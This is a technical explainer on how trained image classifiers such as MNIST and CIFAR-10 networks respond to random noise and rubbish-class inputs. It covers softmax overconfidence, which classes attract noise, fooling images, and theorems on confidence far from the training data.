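# What trained image classifiers do with meaningless noise: rubbish-class inputs as a probe

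## What is a rubbish-class input, and why show one to a classifier?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list. Most modern ones are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose constants (the weights) come from training on labelled examples. The input is a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel, with three numbers per pixel for a colour picture. The first layer computes many weighted sums of those numbers and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The results are that layer's activations. The next layer does the same to these activations, and so on. In a convolutional network, the classic design for pictures, the early layers apply the same small set of weights at every position, so an edge produces the same activations wherever it appears.

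The activations of the last hidden layer form the feature vector, a summary of the picture that had 84 numbers in LeNet-5, an early digit reader, and often has hundreds or thousands in later networks. From the feature vector h the network computes one raw score per class, the logit. For class k the logit is one more weighted sum, z_k = w_k · h + b_k, with weights and a constant that belong to that class. A function named softmax then turns the logits of all K classes into probabilities:

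p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

Every p_k is positive, and they sum to one. The class with the largest probability is the classifier's answer, and that probability is called its confidence, though a high value does not guarantee that the answer is reliable. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, warned against reading softmax probabilities as a direct measure of confidence, because their classifiers also gave high probabilities to images they misclassified and to inputs unlike anything in training.

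Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct label on each labelled picture. In ordinary training, every picture has one of the K labels, never "none of these", so training doesn't directly determine how the network responds to a picture that belongs to none of the K classes.

### MNIST and CIFAR-10

Much of the work on meaningless inputs uses two small datasets. One is MNIST, which holds 70,000 handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, stored as 784 numbers. Its makers scaled every digit to fit a 20 by 20 box and centred it in the image, which leaves most of the margin blank. Good networks misclassify well under 1% of the test digits.

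CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels and stored as 3,072 numbers. Its ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, with 5,000 training pictures in each. Krizhevsky states in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* that the classes do not overlap. "Truck" covers only big trucks, and pickup trucks are in neither "automobile" nor "truck".

Pictures of handwritten digits are a tiny fraction of the inputs an MNIST classifier accepts. Each input has 784 pixels with 256 possible grey levels, so there are 256 to the power 784 possible pictures, a number with almost 1,900 digits. Nearly all of them look like television static, but the classifier assigns a digit to every one.

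### Why softmax cannot abstain

If there are ten classes and all ten logits are equal, each class gets 10%, the least confident output softmax can give. If one logit is 2 and the other nine are 0, the first class gets e² / (e² + 9), or 7.39 / 16.39, which is 45%, and each of the others gets 6%. If the first logit is 5 instead, its class gets 94%.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If we subtract 10 from all of them, so that one is −8 and the other nine are −10, the first class still gets 45%. Softmax always divides the full 100% among the ten classes, so its output doesn't show that all ten logits were strongly negative, which could be a sign that the picture resembles none of the classes.

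An output layer that applies a separate sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), to each class's logit preserves information about how low each logit is. A logit of −8 gives a probability of 0.03%, and a logit of −10 gives 0.005%. These probabilities need not sum to 1, so all ten can be near zero at once, which allows the output to represent "none". This does not guarantee that a trained network will produce low logits for inputs that belong to no class.

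Forcing a classifier to choose a category produces odd results even for pictures full of recognisable content. In *Towards an Understanding of Neural Networks in Natural-Image Spaces*, Fan and Yezzi (2018) tested AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, on hybrid images that combined the fine detail of one photograph with the coarse shapes of another. In their example, the category AlexNet output matched neither photograph. They attributed part of the problem to the lack of a category for exceptions.

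### Rubbish, noise, fooling images and their neighbours

A rubbish-class input is one that a person would say belongs to none of the classifier's categories, regardless of what the classifier outputs. Static shown to a digit classifier is a clear example. Because the definition depends on human judgement, some cases are ambiguous. CIFAR-10's rules exclude pickup trucks from every class, for example, but many people would call a pickup in a photograph a truck.

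A noise input is a rubbish-class input whose pixels are drawn at random rather than optimised. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made 10,000 of these for MNIST classifiers by drawing each of the 784 pixel values independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

A fooling image is a rubbish-class input that someone has optimised until the classifier assigns it to a class with high confidence. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started from random pixels, mutated them, and kept the highest-scoring picture for each digit. In fewer than 50 rounds, they had pictures for all ten digits that still looked like static but that a version of LeNet classified with at least 99.99% confidence.

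An adversarial example, by contrast, starts from a real picture that the classifier gets right. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a hardly perceptible change to such a picture can make a network misclassify it. In the best-known case, from Goodfellow and colleagues, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a tiny change to its pixels. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that is very close to a real one but gets a wrong output.

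Adversarial examples and fooling images are easy to confuse because both are made by optimising pixels against a network, but the classifier makes a different mistake on each. Given an altered photo of a panda, it misses the correct label. None of its labels is correct for a fooling image, so its mistake is to give any of them confidently.

The broadest of these terms is out-of-distribution input, which covers anything from a source other than the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel used both realistic pictures and random noise as out-of-distribution tests. Noise inputs and fooling images are out-of-distribution, but some out-of-distribution inputs are not rubbish. For example, a photograph of a 7 on a house comes from a different source than the MNIST training data, but "7" is still the correct output for an MNIST classifier.

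Researchers call these two cases covariate shift and semantic shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in how the inputs look that leaves the relation between picture and label the same, as with the house number. It defines semantic shift as the appearance of new classes that were not in the training data. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) counts adversarial examples as covariate shift, and therefore as out-of-distribution, but they are not rubbish as long as a person can still see the panda.

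Static fits this scheme awkwardly because it belongs to none of the known classes but hardly forms a new one. The closest match in the survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) is probably the semantic anomaly, a data point that deviates strongly from all the known classes. Open set recognition, by contrast, deals with unfamiliar classes that are comparable to the known ones.

### Where the word "rubbish" comes from

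People who built digit readers used the word "rubbish" well before deep learning became popular. A practical digit reader has to reject marks that are not digits, and Bromley and Denker (1993) tested a way to improve this in *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*.

LeCun and colleagues took up the idea in 1998, in the work on document recognition that also described LeNet-5. One of their training formulas assumed that a picture could come from one of the digit classes or from a background "rubbish" label. Their network gave each class a penalty y_i, lower for a better fit, and the rubbish label had a fixed penalty j. The probability of rubbish was then

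exp(−j) / (exp(−j) + exp(−y_1) + … + exp(−y_K))

If a picture fits no class, every penalty y_i is large and the rubbish label takes nearly all the probability. The constant j is the fixed point of comparison that an ordinary softmax lacks. In that formula, however, j was used in training to stop the procedure from pushing up penalties that were already very large.

In December 2014, two papers brought the subject into the study of deep networks. Nguyen and colleagues coined the term "fooling images". Goodfellow and colleagues used the term "rubbish class examples" in an appendix, defining them as degenerate inputs that a human would not put in any of the training categories. They credited LeCun's group with the extra constant output.

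Later uses of the term have been inconsistent. Goodfellow's popular article *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* described rubbish class examples as inputs that a model assigns to some class with high confidence although they should belong to none. Under that definition, static that a classifier handles correctly doesn't count as rubbish. The definition in the 2014 appendix is better for experiments because it lets researchers fix the inputs in advance and then count how often the classifier fails. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) uses "rubbish class examples" and "fooling images" as synonyms, which leaves no separate term for plain noise.

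Much of the later research on rejecting such inputs is called "out-of-distribution detection", a term that *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining. A search for "rubbish" alone will miss most of the later work.

### What a correct response would look like

A classifier's probabilities indicate which of ten classes an image is likely to belong to. Static belongs to none of them, so it is unclear whether any output can be right. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a standard that depends on the output layer. A softmax should spread its probability almost evenly over the classes, and separate yes-or-no outputs should all be near zero.

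With ten classes, the first standard means a confidence near 10%. In *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, Krotov and Hopfield (2017) made rubbish images to fool one of their models and found that some other models in the same family classified them with about 10% confidence. They compared this to a person who sees at once that the images are meaningless.

The second standard is more informative. An even softmax could mean that the picture might be any of the ten digits or that it is none of them, whereas ten outputs near zero can only mean that it is none of them. Some classifiers express this more directly by returning no label. The method in *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018) returns a set of labels, and that set was empty for all 100 random noise images in a test with 1,000 categories.

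On the same images, Inception-v4, an ordinary softmax network, gave its top class, "kite", an average probability of 8.4%. Confidence has to be judged against the number of classes, and an even split over 1,000 classes would give each one only 0.1%.

Experimenters need a cut-off, and Goodfellow and colleagues counted an error whenever any class received more than 50%. The 45% in the earlier example would not count as an error, although it is four and a half times the even share, so their error rates, if anything, understate how often the classifier is wrongly confident.

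Geirhos and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, suggested a slightly different ideal, in which a sensible observer with no signal falls back on how common each class is. For CIFAR-10, whose classes are equally common, that again means 10% each. But their experiment measured how answers were spread over many pictures. They added noise to photographs from 16 categories until little of the content remained. People then spread their answers fairly evenly across the categories, while AlexNet and GoogLeNet answered "bottle" every time.

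A test on noise has to report both how confident the network is and how often it predicts each class, because one doesn't determine the other. A network might give 99% to some class on every piece of static and still predict all ten classes equally often. That network is overconfident but doesn't favour any class. Another might give each class close to 10% every time, with "frog" always slightly higher, so that it predicts "frog" for every input without being overconfident.

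### Why noise is a useful probe

When a classifier labels a photograph of a frog "frog", the frog largely explains the label, but we can't tell from the label alone whether the network responded to the animal's shape, its green colour or the pond behind it. Random noise contains no frog or pond, so if the network still favours one class, the reason must lie in the network or in how the noise was generated. Goodfellow mentions a network that labelled roughly 70% of random noise samples as horses with high confidence, although nothing in the noise looks like a horse to a human.

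Plain noise is a cleaner probe than a fooling image, because optimising an image towards "7" puts information about the network's "7" into the pixels, and the output then partly reflects the search. Noise is also free and unlimited, needs no labels, and has statistics that the experimenter knows exactly. Researchers still use it for these reasons. *Readout Representation* (2025), for instance, compared uniform noise with natural images at successive layers of the VGG19 network to test whether a property of its activations depended on natural content.

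The explanation also depends on how the noise is drawn, which is easy to forget. Goodfellow and colleagues' normal noise and noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 both count as static, but they are quite different inputs. If MNIST pixels run from 0 for blank to 1 for full ink, about two thirds of the normal values fall outside that range, including the half that are negative, and no scanned digit has negative pixels. In 784-dimensional pixel space, the normal sample lies about 28 units (the square root of 784) from the all-blank image, and the uniform sample about 16. A classifier may therefore favor different classes for the two kinds of noise.

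Part of a network's response to noise can come from weights that training never changed. Noise puts nonzero values in the margins of the image, which are almost always blank in MNIST. If the first layer has separate weights for each pixel, a pixel that is zero in every training digit adds nothing to any sum, so the training error never changes its weights. They keep their random starting values unless the trainer adds a penalty that shrinks all weights. A second network trained on the same digits from a different random start may therefore respond to the same noise differently.

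## How confident are classifiers on plain noise, and which class do they pick?

The usual starting point is Goodfellow and colleagues' Gaussian-noise test, from the appendix to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They tested several MNIST classifiers and a network trained on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 noise inputs for the CIFAR-10 network. For both datasets, they counted any probability above 50% as an error.

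| Classifier | Training data | Error rate on noise | Mean confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with sigmoids | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0% | no errors |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

A maxout network consists of units that each compute several weighted sums and pass on the largest. One such network in the same paper misclassified only 0.94% of the MNIST test set of handwritten digits. On noise, the version with a softmax assigned more than 50% probability to some digit for 9,835 of the 10,000 inputs.

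With separate sigmoids, the maxout network still gave at least one digit more than 50% on about two thirds of the noise, so the softmax's requirement that probabilities sum to one is only part of the problem. Softmax regression, which has no hidden layers, also made errors on most of the noise, so depth isn't the cause either. The radial basis function network made no errors because its outputs are high only near stored templates.

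Hendrycks and Gimpel got similar figures two years later in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Their MNIST classifier, a fully connected network with three layers of 256 units, had a mean confidence of 91% on Gaussian noise and 83% on uniform noise. These averages include all the noise inputs, whereas the table's include only errors. To compare them, we can add back the 165 inputs that the maxout network got right. Its confidence on each must have been between 10% and 50%, so its average over all 10,000 inputs is between 91% and 92%. The same calculation gives about 80% to 82% for the CIFAR-10 network, compared with 77% for Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 classifier, a much deeper residual network (one whose blocks add their output to their input).

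They also trained a residual network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, so an even split would give each class 1%. Mean confidence was again 77% on Gaussian noise, but only 56% on photographs of scenes from another dataset.

Some digit classifiers respond less strongly. In an informal test from the blog post *What do neural nets do on noise inputs?* (2020), a standard convolutional network gave more than 90% confidence to only about 20 of 500 noise inputs, or 4%. The maxout network must have done so for more than a quarter of its noise inputs to average 92.8% confidence.

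### Which classes collect the noise

The errors in Goodfellow and colleagues' test were spread very unevenly across classes. On MNIST, the maxout network classified 45.3% of its errors as 5s and none as 8s, though an even split would have given each digit more than 980. On CIFAR-10, 49.7% of the errors were classified as frogs, and the network never confidently chose airplane, automobile, horse, ship or truck.

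A later MNIST network had nearly the opposite preference. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, fed a million white-noise images to a convolutional network with 99.2% test accuracy, and it labelled most of them as 8. They suggested that 8 shares a lot of structure with other digits, but if that were enough, the maxout network should also have favoured 8, and none of its errors were 8s. Borji and Lin also tested a fully connected network and a recurrent one, which reads the image row by row. Neither labelled any noise image as a 1. This may be because a 1 has less ink than any other digit, while noise fills the whole frame, though they did not test this.

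The CIFAR-10 results agree a little better. Lee and Lee (2023), in *[Re] Pure Noise to the Rescue of Insufficient Data*, tested wide residual networks on 1,000 noise images, and the networks classified every image as a bird, deer or frog. All three are among the five classes predicted for noise in the 2014 test. Predictions for CIFAR-100 photographs were spread more evenly over the classes.

Lee and Lee trained their networks on a deliberately unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, with 5,000 airplanes, about 230 frogs and only 50 trucks. The networks classified none of the noise as airplane, although a classifier without useful evidence might be expected to choose the most common class. Static may look more like an animal in foliage than like a vehicle. Goodfellow's example of a network that labelled most noise as horses fits that explanation, but the convolutional maxout network labelled no noise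 as horse, so at most the preference is for animals in general.

With more classes, classifiers can put nearly all the noise into very few of them. Borji and Lin also tested ready-made classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, on a million images of noise with some wave-like structure. ResNet-152 assigned no images to 564 categories, DenseNet-201 assigned none to 998, and GoogLeNet put all million images in one category. These figures probably overstate the effect, because the noise images were 32 by 32 pixels and the networks were trained on images of 224 by 224.

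### A linear classifier with two classes

The statistics of the noise alone can determine which class is favoured. For example, a linear classifier might have two classes, with logits z_k = w_k · x and no bias term. Its two weight vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, but the weights in the first sum to +4 and those in the second to −4. Brightening every pixel equally therefore raises the first logit and lowers the second.

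If the pixels are independent, with mean m and standard deviation s, then

mean of z_k = m × (sum of the weights in w_k)

standard deviation of z_k = s × (length of w_k)

Uniform pixels between 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29. The logits average +2 and −2, each with a standard deviation of 0.29. Because the weight vectors are at right angles, the logits are uncorrelated, and the gap between them averages 4 with a standard deviation of 0.41. The second class practically never wins, because the gap would have to fall almost ten standard deviations below its average. At a gap of 4, the classifier is 98% confident in the first class.

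When the pixels are instead Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, both logits average 0, and the classifier picks each class half the time. Its median confidence is 72%.

Clipping the same Gaussian noise to the valid range changes the result again. Negative values become 0 and values above 1 become 1, which gives the pixels a mean of 0.32. The classifier then picks the first class almost every time.

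| Noise | Pixel mean | Pixel standard deviation | Mean logits | First class wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 | +2.00 and −2.00 | practically always |
| Gaussian | 0 | 1.00 | 0 and 0 | 50% |
| Gaussian, clipped to 0 to 1 | 0.32 | 0.40 | +1.26 and −1.26 | all but about 4 in a million |

All three rows use the same classifier, so a statement such as "this network classifies static as a 5" is incomplete without the distribution of the static. The term "white noise" isn't enough, because it means that the pixels are uncorrelated but doesn't specify their average or range.

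With more than two classes, even a linear classifier without constants no longer has to pick every class equally often on zero-mean noise. Suppose ten uncorrelated logits all average 0, but one class has a weight vector three times as long as each of the other nine. Its logit has three times the standard deviation, so it is often either the highest or the lowest of the ten. The classifier picks that class about 31% of the time instead of 10%.

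### What a hidden layer changes

Hidden layers upset the balance even for two classes. Many networks use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If a unit's weighted sum is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its output is zero half the time and averages 0.40 overall. The next layer therefore receives inputs with a positive mean, much like uniform pixels.

If we put the two weight vectors from the example on top of a layer of such units, with independent sums, the mean logits become +1.6 and −1.6, each with a standard deviation of 0.58. The classifier, which split zero-mean Gaussian noise evenly before, now picks the first class for all but about 1 in 18,000 inputs.

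Bibi, Alfadly and Ghanem, in *Analytic Expressions for Probabilistic Moments of PL-DNN with Gaussian Input*, derived the general formulas. They considered a network with one hidden layer,

z = B · max(Ax + c, 0) + d

where A and B hold the weights of the two layers, c and d hold their constants, and x is Gaussian noise with mean μ and covariance Σ. The weighted sum at hidden unit v is then also Gaussian. Its mean m_v is entry v of Aμ + c, and its variance s_v² is entry v on the diagonal of AΣAᵀ. After ReLU, the average activation is

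r_v = m_v Φ(m_v / s_v) + s_v φ(m_v / s_v)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the probability of a value below a given point. For m_v = 0 this reduces to s_v / √(2π), the 0.40 above. The mean logit of class k is the weighted sum of these averages:

mean of z_k = B_k1 r_1 + B_k2 r_2 + … + B_kp r_p + d_k

The variance also depends on how the hidden units vary together. If q_uv is the average product of the activations of units u and v, then

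variance of z_k = Σ_u Σ_v B_ku B_kv (q_uv − r_u r_v)

Bibi and colleagues found q_uv for the case where the noise has mean 0 and the first layer has no constants. With ρ as the correlation between the two weighted sums, it is

q_uv = s_u s_v [√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π/2 + arcsin ρ)] / 2π

If two units are uncorrelated, q_uv equals r_u r_v, so they contribute nothing jointly. *Network Moments* (Alfadly, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) later extended the variance formula to noise with any mean, but the extended formula includes an infinite series that has to be approximated.

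The formulas also give the mean and variance of the gap between two logits if the difference between their rows of B is used in place of a single row. If the mean gap is several times its standard deviation, one class will nearly always have the higher logit. The formulas assume Gaussian pixels, but they should be roughly right for uniform noise too, since each hidden unit in a fully connected network adds up hundreds of independent pixels and such sums are close to Gaussian.

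The formulas are only approximate for deeper networks. Bibi and colleagues kept one ReLU layer and replaced the layers before and after it with linear approximations around a chosen input. In networks with random weights and up to four layers, the predicted means closely matched simulations at every noise level they tried.

They also tested a trained LeNet, with 75,000 noise samples per run and 200 runs. The simulated mean was within about 10% of the formula for seven of the ten digits, but only 58% of the predicted value for the digit 4. The simulated variance was about half the predicted value for every digit. This test is weak evidence about pure static, because the noise was added to a real digit and was faint, with a variance around 1 on a scale where pixels run from −127.5 to 127.5. A linear approximation works best close to the point where it was made, and static is far from any digit.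 For a trained deep network, the formulas explain why some class has an advantage, but simulation is a safer way to find out which one.

### Pixel range and normalisation

Most image classifiers rescale their input before the first layer, so "Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1" could describe the noise before or after rescaling. Lee and Lee, following earlier work, subtracted 0.4914 from the red channel of each CIFAR picture and divided the result by 0.2023, with similar numbers for green and blue. If an experimenter feeds in standard Gaussian noise after this step, the first layer receives it unchanged. If the noise is fed in before this step, the red values reaching the first layer have a mean of −2.4 and a standard deviation of 4.9. A black pixel also becomes −2.4, so the noise is centred on black and half of its values are darker than any photograph can be.

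Even the standard deviation used as the divisor varies between projects. Lee and Lee calculated 0.2470 for the red channel of CIFAR-10, but several papers use 0.2023. Dividing by the smaller number makes the same noise 22% stronger when it reaches the network. In the 2014 test, Goodfellow and colleagues preprocessed the CIFAR-10 pictures to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so their noise varied about twice as much as the pictures did.

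One way to avoid such mismatches is to base the noise on the statistics of the photographs. Zada, Benou and Irani (2021), in *Pure Noise to the Rescue of Insufficient Data*, drew each colour channel from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the training images, then clipped the values to between 0 and 1. Lee and Lee generated noise the same way, and all of it still fell into three classes, so brightness and contrast can't be the whole explanation.

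Batch normalisation probably contributes. This common type of layer subtracts a mean from each channel of activations, divides by a standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. During training, it takes the mean and standard deviation from the current batch of pictures. At test time, it uses averages stored during training, which were computed from photographs.

Static can have the same pixel statistics as photographs and still produce very different activations. Suppose a filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, and neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.95 in photographs but none in static. The standard deviation of the filter's output is then about 4.5 times as large on static as on photographs. Dividing both outputs by the standard deviation stored during training doesn't change that ratio. If a ReLU follows, with no learned shift, the average activation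 is about 1.8 on static, compared with about 0.4 on photographs. Hundreds of channels may be off by different amounts, and each raises some logits and lowers others.

Zada and colleagues encountered this mismatch when they added noise images to the training data. Accuracy fell below that of a network trained without noise until they normalised the noise separately from the photographs. The mismatch can also affect testing. If an experimenter forgets to switch the network from training mode to test mode, it will normalise a batch of pure noise using that batch's own statistics, and may give the images quite different labels from those it would give in test mode.

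### Favourites before training

A network can favour a class before training. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, analysed untrained fully connected networks on Gaussian inputs, with random weights and zero bias terms. A ReLU network can give nearly every input the same label, even though nothing in this setup distinguishes the classes. In a very wide network, each logit varies by about the same amount from input to input, but its average depends on the random weights and differs between classes. The network therefore predicts the class with the highest average most of the time, as in the example with a hidden layer.

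The same effect appeared with real pictures. Most untrained convolutional networks with ReLU and max pooling (which keeps only the largest activation in each small patch) put nearly all of CIFAR-10's cat and dog pictures in one class. Networks with a symmetric activation function and average pooling usually put half in each class. Larger pooling patches strengthened the bias, and so did extra depth where a bias already existed.

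Training has to remove this bias for real pictures. Francazi and colleagues showed that on a balanced dataset with N classes,

accuracy ≤ 1 − (largest class share − 1/N)

A CIFAR-10 classifier with 95% accuracy therefore can't assign more than 15% of the test pictures to any one class. No such limit applies to noise, because accuracy is measured only on the test pictures. So a network can classify 99% of digits correctly and still put nearly half of the noise inputs in one class.

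The position of the normalisation layers also affects how evenly an untrained network spreads its predictions across classes. In *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025), Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues compared untrained networks that normalise before ReLU with ones that normalise after it. Normalising after ReLU consistently produced nearly equal class shares, both on Gaussian inputs and on CIFAR-10. This makes sense for batch normalisation, because it then subtracts the positive average that ReLU creates. Normalising before ReLU, which is common practice, preserved the bias towards some classes or made it worse, depending on the depth and the type of normalisation.

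In these untrained networks, the favoured class varied randomly with the starting weights. Some of that randomness may remain after training, so the preference for 5 in the 2014 test may be specific to one network. To support a claim about an architecture, researchers should train it several times from different random seeds and report the class shares for each run.

The 2023 analysis also found the initial bias in vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and compare them with one another. Those transformers were untrained, so the result doesn't show which classes a trained one would favour.

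### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and answers in words, so unlike a softmax classifier, it can answer that an object isn't there. *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (2024) describes a test in which the picture was Gaussian noise and the right answer was always "No". The models were right 69% to 72% of the time on questions about locating an object, but only 15% to 16% of the time on questions about the visual context of a scene, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

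The static had no meaningful content in either case, so the difference must come from the questions. This may be partly because these models rely heavily on text. The same researchers examined the internals of one model, LLaVA-1.5, and found that almost none of its attention went to the image while it produced its answer.

*Mirage Probes* (2026) cites work by Tong and colleagues, who found that vision-language models give confident and often correct answers to questions about a picture even when no picture is supplied. Such a model's confident answer about static may therefore have nothing to do with the static. Asking the same question without an image would be a useful control, though ordinary classifiers don't need it.

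## Does confidence grow or fade as inputs move away from the data?

Static is far from every training image, so a network's confidence on it depends on how the network behaves at that distance. For a very common kind of network, confidence provably approaches 100% along almost any line leading away from the data. In measurements on eight datasets, however, predictions moved towards a constant, cautious output as the inputs became less like the training data. These results need not conflict, because they concern different ways of moving away from the data, but neither settles what happens with ordinary static.

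### Why linear scores keep growing

The logit of a linear classifier is w_k · x + b_k. If the input moves a distance t in the direction of w_k, the logit rises by t times the length of w_k, no matter how far the input has already moved. Linear models therefore give more extreme outputs far from the training data than near it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Goodfellow and colleagues, uses this to explain both adversarial examples and confident errors on rubbish-class inputs.

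The number of pixels matters too. If we change each of n pixels by ε, always in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. With 784 pixels, ε = 0.1 and every weight of size 0.05, the rise is 3.9. If we choose the direction of each change at random, most of the changes cancel and the typical effect is only 0.14. Gaussian static with a standard deviation of 1 makes changes about ten times as large, so its typical effect is 1.4. That can create substantial differences between logits, even though the static wasn't designed to favor any class.

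Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks inherit this behaviour because designers choose nearly linear units, such as ReLU and maxout, to make training easier. To illustrate this, they changed an image of a handwritten 4 step by step along one fixed direction in input space and recorded the ten logits of a maxout network. The logits followed visibly straight segments. The network gave the same wrong answers over wide stretches, and its predictions became extreme once the image had turned into rubbish. The illustration covered only one digit and one direction, but there is now a general proof.

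### The theorem for ReLU networks

A ReLU network as a whole isn't linear, but it consists of linear pieces. Each hidden unit is either on, passing its weighted sum along, or off, giving zero. As long as no unit switches, every layer is linear apart from its constants, and so is the whole network. There are only finitely many on-off patterns, so the network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides. In region l the logits are

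f(x) = V_l x + a_l

where row k of the matrix V_l holds the effective pixel weights for class k, and a_l holds the constants.

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a result for networks in which no region's weight matrix V_l has two identical rows. For every input x outside a set of zero volume, the probability of some class k on the scaled input αx tends to 1 as α grows.

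The proof follows the ray αx outwards. Every region is convex, so a straight line between two points of a region never leaves it. A ray that has left a region therefore can't come back to it. Since the regions are finite in number, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves. Let v_k be row k of V in this last region. The lead of class k over class j is

α (v_k − v_j) · x + (a_k − a_j)

Let k be the class with the largest v_k · x. Its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α, while the second term stays fixed. Ties for the largest value occur only on flat slices of the input space, which have no volume. Because every lead grows without limit, the softmax probability of class k approaches 1.

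Confidence rises quickly as the input is scaled up. Suppose one logit leads nine equal ones by 1 and the constants are zero. Its class then gets a confidence of e / (e + 9), or 23%. Multiplying the input by 5 only makes the picture brighter, but if the input stays in the same region, the lead grows to 5 and the confidence to 94%. At a factor of 10, the confidence is 99.96%.

The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, average and max pooling, and batch normalisation in test mode, which is linear apart from a constant. Dividing all logits by a fixed "temperature" before the softmax, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only postpones the rise in confidence. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extended the argument to cases where only part of the input grows, in this case the time of the forecast, while the brain scan stays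 the same.

Hein and colleagues thought it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate the condition about identical rows, unless its output was constant anyway. The condition does fail if every unit in some layer switches off along the ray, because V is then zero and only constants remain. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra et al., 2026) describes a similar case among 15 small networks trained to reproduce x², each with one input and GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU. The outputs of fourteen grew without limit in both directions, but the other network had only positive input weights, and its output flattened out as x became more negative. Networks with thousands of inputs have many more ways to keep some units on, so the exception is probably rarer in them.

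The same experiments suggest that the outputs of a GELU network usually grow in both directions along a line, because although each unit is flat on one side, the network combines units that face opposite ways. A network of sigmoid units levelled off, because each unit's output stays between 0 and 1. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proved that infinitely wide fully connected networks also have bounded outputs if they contain at least one layer normalisation, which rescales the activations of each input separately. Bounded logits still permit high confidence, since a lead of 10 is enough for 99.96%.

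Experiments in low dimensions match the theorem well. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) found that, on two-dimensional data, all fully connected ReLU models gave extreme probabilities outside the training distribution, while nonparametric Bayesian models stayed around 0.5.

The theorem doesn't specify how far an input must be from the data before confidence becomes high, and the distance varies enormously. Hein and colleagues multiplied uniform noise by growing factors until their networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. For an MNIST network trained to give low confidence on noise, it was 3 × 10¹⁵. The theorem applies to that network too, but no camera will produce an input that large.

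### Units that respond only near a stored point

Some classifiers are instead designed to lose confidence as inputs move away from the data. A radial basis function unit computes exp(−γ‖x − c‖²), where c is a stored point and γ sets how quickly the response falls with distance. The response is 1 at c and practically zero far from it. If every logit is a weighted sum of such units, all the logits approach zero far from the stored points, and softmax gives the classes nearly equal probabilities.

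Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. With K classes, every probability is within ε of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest stored point satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε))

Here A measures how much the weights of two classes can differ in total. For ten classes, γ = 0.1 and A = 100, every class is within one percentage point of 10% once the distance r reaches 8.3. Raising A to a million increases that distance only to 12.7. Uniform static is farther away than either, at about 16 units from a blank image or any crisp black-and-white digit.

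The drawback is that a unit that compares pictures pixel by pixel generalises poorly. It barely responds to a digit shifted slightly to one side, because the shifted digit is far from the stored one. Goodfellow and colleagues' shallow network of such units averaged only 60.6% confidence on clean test digits. It misclassified 55.4% of their adversarial examples, though with just 1.2% confidence on the mistakes (its outputs were separate probabilities, so all of them could be low). They described a trade-off in which linear units respond to everything in a certain direction, including things they shouldn't, while radial units respond to very little.

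Goodfellow and colleagues tried stacking radial units in layers and using other units with squared terms. Every model that suppressed distant inputs strongly enough to resist adversarial changes had a high error rate even on its own training set.

### Predictions that drift back to a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) reported in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that networks with high-dimensional inputs tend to become less confident on unfamiliar inputs. They compared the networks' outputs with the "optimal constant solution", the best output a network could give if it had to ignore its input. For an ordinary classifier, this is the frequency of each label in the training data, which for CIFAR-10 is an even split across the classes.

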